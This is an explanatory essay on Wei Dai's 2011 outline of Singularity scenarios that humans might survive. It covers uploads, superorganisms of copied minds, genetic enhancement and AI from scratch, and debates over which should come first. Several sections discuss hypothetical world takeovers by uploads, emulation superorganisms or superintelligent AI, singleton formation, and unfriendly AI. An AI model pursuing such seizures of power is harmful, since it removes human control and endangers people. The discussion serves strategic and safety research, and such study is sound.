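# Wei Dai's 2011 outline of Singularity scenarios that are not completely disastrous

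## What the outline lists and what question it answers

On 6 July 2011 Wei Dai posted "Outline of possible Singularity scenarios (that are not completely disastrous)" on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It is a short nested list of the ways humanity, or at least its values, might survive the arrival of intelligence far greater than our own. Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, an electronic currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. He discussed technological futures on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists from the late 1990s, and has posted on LessWrong since 2009, often about decision theory, ethics and AI.

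The Singularity, in these discussions, is the point when intelligence far above the human level appears and begins to shape the future. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and thought science might achieve this by several means, around which Dai built his list.

The post is terse, and Dai apologised in case it was too cryptic, explaining that he was writing mostly for his own future reference. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records 40 comments on the post. It also shows that he had already written about several subjects that the outline covers in two or three words, which may explain his brevity. In November 2009 he created a LessWrong wiki page on the debate over how fast an AI could improve itself, and in 2010 he posted "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit" and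 "Metaphilosophical Mysteries". The outline has an entry for each of these subjects. A regular reader of the forum in 2011 could therefore understand much of the list from memory.

### Looking back from the futures that went well

Dai invites the reader to look into the future of "our Everett branch", pick out the sub-branches in which humanity or human or moral values have survived the Singularity, and trace back how each got there. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own world, and an Everett branch is one of those worlds, as Zack_M_Davis and Vladimir_Nesov explain in *Everett Branch*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), such a world has a single past but branches into many futures. Working backwards therefore suits Dai's purpose,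 because each surviving future has only one history to trace.

The outline sets a low bar for survival. Dai's wording is "humanity and/or human/moral values", so a future without living humans counts if something else carries on what they cared about. A future in which people live on among powers that do not share their values also counts. One commenter thought that any Singularity would be disastrous even by this standard.

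Dai keeps this exercise apart from the question of which direction we should try to nudge the future in, which he thinks "logically ought to come second". He took up that second question a week later, in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). The LessWrong strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, begun in 2012, opens with his wording of it, except that its writer put "intelligence explosion" where Dai had "Singularity". (An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability as an AI improves itself.)

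Some invented numbers show why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that in 90 futures out of 100 the first technology to arrive is AI that people program or train from scratch, and that human values survive in 5% of those. In the other 10, the first to arrive is uploads, which are particular people's minds running as software, and values survive in half of them. Values then survive in 4.5 futures with AI first and 5 with uploads first, so uploads came first in more than half of the futures where values survive, but in only a tenth of all futures. This wouldn't mean that we should push for uploads. The 50% might hold only in futures where uploading turned out to be easy anyway, and the push might fail or speed up something worse.

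A commenter objected to the quantum framing. The commenter wrote that future Everett branches contain only some of the outcomes that are subjectively probable now, and that they represent what will happen despite our best efforts. In the commenter's view, Dai was instead considering the outcomes that are probable if nobody tries to avoid any of them, or if such attempts are unlikely to succeed.

Of the two complaints, the one about probability is correct. Much of our uncertainty concerns facts that are already settled. Someone who has never computed the thousandth decimal of the square root of two may give each digit one chance in ten, but the digit is the same in every branch. The same is true of some entries in the outline. One reason it offers for an AI's turning out harmless is that morality is objective, presumably in the sense that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it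 and act on it. That is either true in every branch or true in none. So the list reads better as a list of possibilities that Dai could not rule out, which fits his description of them as scenarios that "seem to have non-negligible probability" and lets every entry stay where it is.

The complaint about effort is harder to answer. People will think about lists like this one and act on their conclusions, and their actions will change which futures are probable. It seems to me that Dai's first question can be answered only to some degree before saying something about the second.

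### The list

Dai sorts the top level of the outline by which technology arrives first, and he assumes readers know the terms. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is software that runs a particular person's mind by emulating their brain. Two months before the outline, Dai had posted a link to Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, whose abstract describes programs that emulate brains closely enough to substitute for human labor. Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising human intelligence by genetic, pharmaceutical or brain-computer methods. "Code" is Dai's heading for AI from scratch, which people program or train rather than copy from a brain. Friendly AI is a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values, and unfriendly AI is its opposite.

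A singleton, a concept Bostrom (2005) introduced in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. "FOOM" was slang at the time for an intelligence explosion. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued over whether one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world in this way (a "local" FOOM) or whether many competing projects would advance together.

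In plainer words than Dai's, and with his later additions marked, the list runs as follows.

1. Uploads come first.
   - They become superintelligent, by modifying themselves or by building Friendly AI, and then take over the world.
   - They take over the world as a superorganism, a large group of uploads that acts as one. After that they modify themselves or build Friendly AI at leisure, or the world stays in stasis (added).
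   - They compete with one another. Later a singleton forms (added), or an AI undergoes an intelligence explosion (added), or no singleton forms at all.
2. Enhanced humans come first.
   - Someone, probably a government, clones a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.
   - Parents enhance their children genetically, step by step, probably through a market.
   - Drugs raise intelligence.
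   - Direct interfaces connect brains to computers.
   - Whichever it is, a question follows: do uploads or code come next?
3. AI from scratch comes first.
   - The project is international, national, or the work of a large corporation or a small organization.
   - It lies somewhere between total openness and total secrecy.
   - Its builders plan for Friendliness, or things turn out tolerably without a plan. Planners might write the AI's goals and decision process by hand, or have it work out what humanity would want on better reflection (coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV), or teach it to do philosophy. Without a plan, the cause might be objective morality, values that converge by evolution, ordinary game theory among competing AIs, or "acausal" game theory, in which minds that cannot communicate still take account of one another.
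   - The AI pulls ahead locally, or many AIs compete.
4. Human enhancement and AI develop simultaneously, each complementing the other (added).

The additions under competing uploads came from a commenter, who pointed out that this competition could still end in a singleton or in an AI's intelligence explosion.

The headings name what comes first, so they give little information about the final outcome. Friendly AI is named twice under uploads, and it is the aim of every planned approach under AI from scratch. Enhanced humans could also reach it, since their branch has no ending of its own and leads to uploads or code. Two people might therefore hope for different branches and still want the same final state.

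The branches are also structured differently. Dai lists outcomes under uploads and mostly methods under enhanced humans. Under AI from scratch, he lists four features of a project, and any future on that branch needs a value for each. There are four sizes of project, two degrees of secrecy (counting only the ends of the scale), seven explanations of why the result is tolerable, and two patterns of takeoff, which makes 112 combinations. Some make little sense (for instance, ordinary game theory among AIs presupposes that several AIs compete), but these few lines still cover many more scenarios than they seem to.

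### The dispute over what comes first

The outline has a fourth branch because a commenter rejected the way it sorted the scenarios. The commenter argued that people already use machines to amplify their own intelligence, while machine intelligence is growing at the same time. Engineers build machines to make up for human weaknesses, so in the commenter's view the two are complementary, and an outline that treats them as rival routes leaves out the futures we will actually get.

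Dai answered that amplification comes first if pure machine intelligences exceed the augmented humans "in aggregate intelligence/power/wealth" at a level significantly above baseline human intelligence. Otherwise, uploads or code come first, depending on what the machines are. He added the word "aggregate" during the exchange, after realising that comparing one machine with one person did not make much sense.

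In a hypothetical history, parents begin selecting embryos for intelligence in year 0, and by year 40 millions of the resulting children are adults and run many of the world's laboratories and companies. If machines overtake humanity as a whole in year 40, humanity is already well above its old level, so the history belongs under enhanced humans. If this happens in year 10 instead, the oldest of these children are still at school, and the people being overtaken are ordinary ones. The history then belongs under uploads if the machines are emulated brains, and under AI from scratch if they are not. If it happens in year 25, when the first few of the selected generation are just starting work, the rule doesn't clearly determine where the history belongs.

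The commenter was not satisfied and argued that the most important enhancements will be machines that process what people sense before it reaches the brain, process their actions on the way out, and do a growing share of the thinking without the brain. A human with a robot army functions much like a robot army alone. Eventually the human becomes unnecessary and a small burden, but little changes at that moment. The commenter thought that this point would be far off, hard to measure and a poor basis for a classification.

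This is a difficulty because Dai's rule compares people with machines but does not say on which side to count the army. If the army counts as part of its owner, the machines may not overtake anybody as long as the owner keeps command, but if it counts separately, they may have done so long before the owner loses command. The three quantities could also give different results if machines did most of the world's thinking while people still legally owned most of its wealth.

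Dai replied that one of two complementary things can still happen first. He asked whether the chance was really negligible that genetic engineering or drugs would raise human intelligence significantly before machine intelligence got far, or that people of roughly present ability would create, or stumble on, a self-improving AI. The order is clear in both cases, and neither requires a decision about robot armies. The rule works well for biological enhancement but badly for brain-computer interfaces, where person and machine share the work.

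Dai did concede that cases "too close to call" deserved a category, and he added the fourth branch. Its label, "simultaneous/complementary", fits both his view and the commenter's. For Dai, the branch holds the leftover cases in which the timing is close. If the commenter was right, nearly every realistic future belongs there and we learn little from the order of arrival.

### What has no place on the list

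Another commenter proposed a fifth branch, near-lightspeed dispersal. Before the Singularity, humanity colonizes the universe, or simply flies off in every direction, so fast that no disaster on Earth or aboard some of the ships can wipe out everyone. The protection depends heavily on speed. A ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light with a ten-year start would stay ahead of a pursuer moving at almost exactly light speed for about 10,000 years, as measured from Earth. At half the speed of light, the pursuer would catch it in ten years. Dai did not add the proposal to the outline. It answers his question, since humanity survives, but it would have fitted awkwardly among headings that name the first source of higher intelligence.

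Dai remarks that his scenarios seem non-negligible, but he gives no other indication of their probability and does not rank them. *60+ Possible Futures*, a later list of the same general kind, has an explicit threshold. Its compiler offered to add any scenario they thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening. Dai also does not state what any path requires. For cloning, he guesses that a government would run the project, but he does not discuss its cost, the decades the clones would take to grow up, or what would motivate them to work on the problem.

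Global coordination has no branch either. The nearest entry is an international AI project, listed as one of four possible project sizes, with no suggestion that countries agree to hold anything back. *60+ Possible Futures* begins with futures in which people prevent the building of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Dai's question explains part of this gap, because he asks what survives past the Singularity, and a world that prevents it for good never reaches that point. The question does not explain the absence of temporary agreements, in which governments delay AI until uploads or enhanced humans are ready to take it on. Such an agreement could determine which of his branches comes about.

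## Uploads come first

Dai's first branch starts with copying minds that already exist, which might be possible before anyone understands how minds work. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows the language of a program can move it to a new kind of computer without understanding what the program does. For a brain, the equivalent of knowing the language is knowing how small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells behave.

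To make an upload, researchers would first scan a brain. They would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, image the sections with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron and connection through the stack. This process destroys the brain. They would then build a model in which each unit has a rule for how its state changes in response to its neighbours, run the model on a computer, and connect it to a real or virtual body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before the scan, recording activity in the living brain, because a wiring diagram does not show how strongly or how fast neurons respond.

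Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because the same internal causes produce them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Dai's branch requires emulations, since a good imitation of a person could talk about that person's values without acting on them.

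Once a mind is a program, its owner can back up its state, send it over a network, or load it into a second machine. Loading it there creates a second person with the same memories and skills, whom nobody has to raise or train. An upload's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson assumed that a brain needs 10^15 instructions a second, and calculated that nanomechanical computers, which existed only as designs, could run one at about 260 times human speed in a body 7 millimetres tall.

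All three of Dai's sub-branches depend on the copy being good enough. Hanson expected that "proto-uploads" lacking details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would go mad or attempt suicide. Those failures would be obvious, but a copy that did excellent mathematics and cared slightly less about other people might pass every test its makers thought of.

### Superintelligence, then power

In the first sub-branch, superintelligence comes before the takeover, through either self-modification or Friendly AI.

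Unlike an AI built from scratch, an upload that modifies itself starts with human values, so nobody has to write them down, but those values must survive the upgrades. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected most experimental changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. An upload can restore a backup after a change that damages its memory. A small shift in values is harder to detect, partly because the mind that judges each upgrade has already been through the earlier ones. If each of 100 upgrades preserved 99% of what an upload cared about, and the losses compounded, about 37% would remain.

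Uploads that build Friendly AI don't have to modify their own minds, but they have to solve the same problem that human programmers face, with more time and perhaps more talent. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build safe AI.

The outcome depends heavily on who is uploaded first, and the technology doesn't favor kind people. Shulman cites Bostrom's warning that an emulation might repeatedly enhance its own intelligence and then impose objectionable values on everyone. Hanson thought that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if permission to dissect their brains was easier to get. For human values to survive on this path, the first uploads need decent values and a long enough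 lead that they don't have to rush.

### Many copies acting as one

The second sub-branch comes from Shulman's paper. In a comment on his post linking to it, Dai wrote that he had thought he was taking uploads seriously, "but apparently not and neither had anyone else". In the paper, the members of a superorganism are each ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Shulman gives several reasons why a copy might agree to be deleted, any one of which would be enough. Some people think survival is a matter of psychological continuity, and for them losing one copy while a near-identical one continues is like forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Others may think that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier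 might. Employers can also choose whom to copy, so they would need only a few willing people to start with.

Members' willingness to be deleted lets a superorganism use its hardware more productively. The group saves one member at their most rested and alert, starts a copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Emulations that refuse deletion can do neither, and in a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest disadvantage could leave them unable to pay for theirs.

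Deletion also keeps the group loyal. Copies that live for years in different places come to want different things. If the group replaces each copy with a fresh one of the same tested state after a short period of work, their values have little time to drift. Shulman thought a group could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force this way.

His example of war shows how large a superorganism's advantage might be. Two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Inhabitants who care about their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death from a first strike, while a superorganism could rebuild its hardware and copy the surviving tenth until its numbers recovered.

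Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that shared values are hard to maintain in large systems, whose parts adapt to different circumstances, and that people usually achieve strong loyalty only in small groups. Specialised copies learn things that may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that keeps returning to a single template would innovate less. He also thought that contracts and property could achieve most of the gains. An upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

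Hanson's reply is more convincing for the economy than for war, because contracts need someone to enforce them and there may be no such authority in a struggle for control of the world. His point about innovation is also consistent with a superorganism that wins power and then learns very little. The resets that prevent disloyalty would also prevent anyone from changing their mind, which may be what Dai meant by "stasis", the ending he added without explanation.

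Whether human values survive here depends on the template. Shulman wrote that the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarianism. He also worried that competition might make the emulations' values quite inhuman before any group had won, so he recommended carefully selecting and testing the earliest ones. If the template is good, the lack of rivals helps, because the group can work on Friendly AI for as long as it needs.

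### Competition with no one in charge

In the third sub-branch, no upload or group takes over. Hanson described this world in 1994 and later wrote a book about it, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation). Its central result is that cheap copying drives wages down towards the cost of hardware. Slate Star Codex covered the book in *Book Review* (2016).

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a million lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and clients spend $100 billion a year on contract law however many lawyers there are. Running one upload costs $10,000 a year for hardware and power. One lawyer uploads, and her first copy earns almost $100,000, which leaves almost $90,000 after running costs. The next copy earns nearly as much. At two million lawyers the wage is $50,000, and copying is still profitable. Copying stops at ten million lawyers,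 when each earns $10,000 and spends all of it on hardware and power. Lawyers with biological bodies can't live on that, so they leave the profession. If the running cost then halves, the wage falls to $5,000 and there is work for twenty million.

Some uploads would refuse to make copies that had to live so poorly, but their refusal would hardly matter. Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year, and most uploads insist on $5,000 beyond that while one will accept $1,000. That one keeps copying itself until the wage falls to $11,000. Hanson concluded that a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of a single person.

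Clients in this example get ten times as much legal work for the same money, and the $100 billion goes to whoever supplies the hardware and power. Hanson therefore expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, so people who owned shares could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to diversify their assets, and politicians to tax uploads and copies instead of banning them.

For people to survive in such a world, a much larger population of faster uploads has to respect their property. Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to short people killing all the tall ones, which doesn't happen because the groups mix and nobody knows who would be next, so he wanted uploads to live, work and trade among ordinary people. But he predicted that selection would quickly change uploads, favouring those who value life when it is hard, spend nothing on "frills" that don't raise productivity, and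 think of deletion as a small loss. The comparison with short people becomes weaker as uploads change in these ways.

Shulman was more pessimistic about unrestrained competition. If a change to the software raises productivity but carries some risk of altering values, rivals who refuse it fail, and over time the population might become one that earlier people would consider worthless. This risk gives uploads a reason to form a singleton later, which is the first path that Dai added. Shulman sketched how mutually distrustful superorganisms could form one by treaty, with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The teams can inspect everything, because resetting them afterwards erases any secrets they have learned.

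In the other path Dai added, the uploads build an AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion. Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran on hardware of competitive cost. The era might seem long to the uploads, but at 260 times human speed they would live through five centuries in about two calendar years. After that, the fate of human values would depend on the AI, as it does in Dai's third branch, except that the AI's programmers would be uploads, whom competition might already have changed.

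### What researchers can map and run

The largest brain map by number of neurons is of a fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* on 3 September that Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others had published a map of the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many.

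Researchers have densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.2% of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the human brain, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The largest complete brain simulated from a map is also a fly's. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 neurons controlling a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its connections, so it cannot form memories. Teams have run simulations near the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, but with simplified neurons and without any real person's wiring. Nobody is close to an upload by the standard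 of the diary example.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which researchers mapped in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's $8.6 trillion. Another proportional fall that large would cut the human figure to about $52 billion. These sums are rough, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The mouse figure is close to the low end of a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, which Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better AI tracing has since reduced the need for proofreading, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion.

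Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram. Sceptics cited in Schons, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, point out that researchers have had the roundworm's diagram for almost forty years and still have no convincing digital worm. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice light scatters too much for microscopes to see single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers will therefore have to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their wiring and chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives a more hopeful forecast for animals with fewer than a million neurons, saying that faithful emulations might arrive within the decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

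### Would brain-inspired AI arrive first?

The main objection to the branch is that this research might produce "neuromorphic" AI first. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, neuroscientists may discover how parts of the brain learn and plan. Programmers could then build those methods into an AI that isn't a copy of any person and doesn't have any person's values. Such an AI would belong under Dai's third heading. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit took this danger seriously. They tentatively advised against accelerating emulation, mainly because doing so would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner.

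One reader of the workshop's report on LessWrong doubted that neuromorphic AI would arrive first. The reader argued that a good model of a neuron is only a component, and that neurons are as far from a mind as transistors are from ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to put them together, and that its simpler parts will be simulated before the whole.

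Some recent evidence supports the second view. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish in which researchers mapped part of the hindbrain and produced the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain so far, without needing to map the rest of the brain. One circuit for predicting sensations is a long way from a general AI, but the study shows that researchers can gain knowledge about learning from a partial map.

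Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested reducing the danger by developing scanning first and concentrating on uploading actual people. If the scans are ready before the theory, there is less time for anyone to exploit a partial understanding. Mapping is ahead of recording today, but emulation still lacks a general account of how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and a designer of neuromorphic AI would want that account too.

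Hanson's scenario assumed that building AI from scratch would be one of the hardest design tasks people ever faced, but by 2026 language models do a great deal of intellectual work without copying the brain's architecture. In the comments on *[link] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, the paper's author, evidently Shulman, wrote that emulation probably would not come first and that the paper explored what would follow if it did. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and are not obviously more trustworthy. Its main exception is a world in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

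AI might also speed up emulation, since it already traces most of the neurons in brain maps. For uploads to still come first in Dai's sense, AI would have to become good enough to help reconstruct a human brain while remaining, in aggregate, less capable than the people using it.

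## Enhanced humans come first

In Dai's second branch, people improve the biological brain. Some people already think far better than others, and genetic methods only have to produce more people who think that well, which doesn't require scanning a brain or understanding how it works. Drugs and implants are meant to improve people who are already alive.

### The four routes

Cloning starts with someone whose ability is already known. Technicians would take DNA from von Neumann's remains, surrogate mothers would carry the embryos, and a very large number of cloned boys would need people to raise them. Few couples would volunteer for this, which may be why Dai expected a government to run the program.

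Gradual genetic enhancement relies on ordinary parents choosing among their embryos. A couple using IVF usually has several, and a clinic can read the DNA of each and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score to help the parents choose. Each choice changes little, but the changes accumulate over many families and generations.

Drugs would work sooner, since they act on adults. A commenter on the outline expected them to improve alertness or stamina but to have only minor effects on productivity, and said people had been waiting for a pharmaceutical revolution since the 1960s.

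Another commenter thought that brain-computer interfaces would make a distinct kind of Singularity only if the software part of a mind grew much faster than the biological part, until someone could remove the biological part without losing much. The result would be close to an upload, but made without scanning a brain.

The other three routes leave people with brains that run at the usual speed, die at the usual age and cannot be copied. A world full of people as capable as John von Neumann would produce excellent science, but it would not yet contain intelligence far above the human level. That has to come from uploads or AI, so the branch ends with the question of which one the enhanced humans will build.

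One commenter wondered whether they would need to build either, since people with an IQ of 250 might cure ageing and settle space by themselves, then develop AI in small, careful steps. But Dai had already said that a world without any superintelligence was unlikely to remain stable over the billions of years ahead.

### Dai's argument for geniuses before AI

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, posted on 13 July 2011, Dai assumed that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, made from scratch or by improving human minds, because without one, an unfriendly superintelligence will probably appear eventually, or civilisation will collapse. The choice to attempt AI directly depends on how hard Friendly AI is to build. Dai wrote that if it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in pushing for AI first.

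Dai also assumed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, forming an inverted U. He did not explain why, but the likely reasoning is that people much less intelligent than us could not build a dangerous AI at all. More intelligent people could build one without knowing how to give it the right goals, and people far more intelligent than that would either get the goals right or realise that they couldn't, and stop.

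Dai felt that present humans are "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly superintelligence. A Friendly one must meet an extra requirement, so building it probably takes more intelligence. If he was right, we are in a dangerous range of intelligence, where an honest attempt at Friendly AI mostly adds risk.

He therefore suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until the resulting children had become adult researchers. Other ways to enhance humans were drugs, brain surgery and uploading. He also expected failure to be less bad on this path, because a disaster caused by enhanced humans would be more likely to leave a future with some human values.

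The weakest step is the assumption of a fixed minimum of intelligence. A commenter replied that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates, so the same species could invent windmills and, much later, space shuttles. Dai answered that there is a time limit of at most a century, since enhancement or uploading will probably arrive by then without any special push. Solving the problem after that would be as bad as being unable to solve it.

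### Pricing an army of clones

In *Modest Superintelligences* (March 2012), Dai asked what people could still do if an intelligence explosion turned out to be impossible. His first stage was 100,000 clones with von Neumann's level of ability, educated and "indoctrinated from birth" to work together on one goal. He suggested that this goal be the second stage, 10 billion emulations of von Neumann running at ten times human speed. Here, at least, he answered the question at the end of this branch of his outline by having the clones build uploads.

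Dai estimated the cost at about $100 billion, comparable to the Apollo programme, assuming $10 million per clone. These figures don't agree, because $100 billion would pay for 10,000 clones, and 100,000 would cost $1 trillion.

A commenter asked why a government shouldn't just hire brilliant people. Dai replied that the 10,000th most intelligent person in the world is much less productive than the first, and that clones with the same upbringing would have similar values and cooperate more easily. If he was wrong about this, he would have accepted a team of 10,000 top people instead.

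Another commenter pointed out that clones would inherit von Neumann's genes but not the rest of what made him exceptional. Suppose he was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average, and genes account for half the variation in ability. The best guess is then that genes gave him three of the six, so a typical clone would be about one in 750. On those assumptions, about 8,000 of the 100,000 clones would have an IQ above 160, and only about one would equal the original. A normal distribution implies that about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people are already above 160, so the project would depend more on the clones' common training and purpose than on their rarity. Dai thought the best education money could buy might raise the estimate. Another reader noted that von Neumann may have come from an unusually able family, which would also raise it.

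One commenter wrote that nobody could yet clone humans, and that a method like the one that produced Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Another said the plan sounded "kind of, well, totalitarian".

### Would enhancement arrive in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued in a 2008 book chapter for pursuing AI before human enhancement. If AI is far harder than enhancement, he wrote, working on Friendly AI does no harm, but if AI is easier, "the wait could be fatal". He thought that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help in only a small range of cases, and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large range.

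Dai thought this overlooked a likely case, in which unfriendly AI is about as hard to achieve as human enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder. An attempt at Friendly AI would then take resources away from enhancement. It would also make unfriendly AI more likely to come first, because ideas and code leak to less careful builders, rivals feel challenged to compete, and it is awkward to campaign against building AI while building one.

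The case for enhancing humans first depends on whether enhancement arrives in time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that going straight for AI succeeds 5% of the time, and that enhanced researchers succeed 40% of the time if enhancement arrives in time. If nothing good happens when it arrives too late, enhancing humans first is better only if the chance of arriving in time exceeds 12.5%, because 12.5% of 40% is 5%. A 30% chance of arriving in time gives a 12% overall chance of success, and a 10% chance gives 4%. If enhanced researchers would succeed only 10% of the time, the chance of arriving in time would have to exceed 50%.

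A commenter on Dai's post disputed both numbers that favour enhancement. The commenter argued that once humanity can build unfriendly AI, economic and political pressure will produce it within a few decades, which is probably too soon for a new generation of enhanced people, and that smarter people might feel the same pressure. Dai replied that Friendly AI would probably be too slow as well. He argued that enhancement has a better chance than Friendly AI of arriving before unfriendly AI, because Friendly AI is by definition at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, while the difficulty of enhancement isn't necessarily tied to either. He also thought smarter people would be less tempted to skip safety, because they would see the danger more clearly and find safety less of an extra burden.

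This second reply is less convincing. Another commenter described motivating the geniuses to reduce AI risk as "itself an alignment problem". Dai's argument holds only if they see the danger and care about it more than about money, rivalry or an interesting problem.

### Is intelligence what is missing?

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, addressed the question in 2013 in the series *AI Risk and Opportunity* and listed Dai's outline among the earlier articles. He expected the world to settle within a couple of centuries into one of four stable outcomes: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government powerful enough to prevent advanced AI. He then weighed five considerations about enhancement.

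- Friendly AI might need a large team with IQs above 200, while people of 130–170 could build unfriendly AI given a few more decades, much computing power, and trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted it.
- Friendly AI researchers might keep an enhancement method for themselves. He thought this would be very hard, unless the method had a drawback such as a 10% risk of cancer, so that only the most devoted would use it.
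- Enhancement would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth. He gave this the most weight and leaned, sadly, towards the view that slower growth gives Friendly AI a better chance.
- It might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them recognised the danger. He was not convinced that this effect would be large.
- It might make designers' understanding matter more in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge. He agreed, but doubted that this would change the outcome.

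Dai estimated that people with IQs of 130–170 could work out Friendly AI in 50–150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people building unfriendly AI, which is easier. He thought that if they failed, it would probably be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140.

The estimate supports Dai's side more than Muehlhauser's doubts suggest. Fifty years is long enough to raise two generations, and the condition about not racing would provide the delay Dai wanted. But if philosophical skill is the bottleneck, breeding for IQ would use much of that time to select for the wrong trait. One reader objected that even if training in rationality is what matters, more intelligent students would learn it faster.

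By 2025 Dai partly shared Muehlhauser's doubt, using himself as evidence. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he estimated his IQ at around 135, perhaps somewhat higher, and said cryptography was full of people much smarter than he was. Yet others had ignored several of his ideas for years before rediscovering them. He thought he might have done better because he habitually looked for flaws in his own ideas and had no employer to please. He wrote that if overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay important conclusions by decades even among more intelligent people, genetic enhancement may not be enough unless something also reduces those problems. One person's account of his own success is weak evidence, and Dai partly acknowledged this by listing luck as a possible explanation.

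A commenter on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) made the same point more broadly. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and said that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. Another reader thought the figure was too high, and revised estimates ranged from 1 to 7.5 million, which hardly affects the argument. These people may have different priorities or disagree about the danger, but either explanation is a problem for a plan that depends on intelligence leading to concern.

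### Halting AI while people improve

Yudkowsky has since changed his strategy. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he now regards enhancement as a main way out, or the main one, if people first manage to delay AI for a while. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about superintelligence. They imagine a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who guide the world through the transition. They accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but think this problem is more manageable than an AI whose mind nobody understands.

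Dai held this position long before it was common. He describes stopping AI and raising human intelligence as his early "plan A", and says he was the first to argue for a pause on the grounds that AI safety is technically difficult, making the argument in 2004 and again in 2011.

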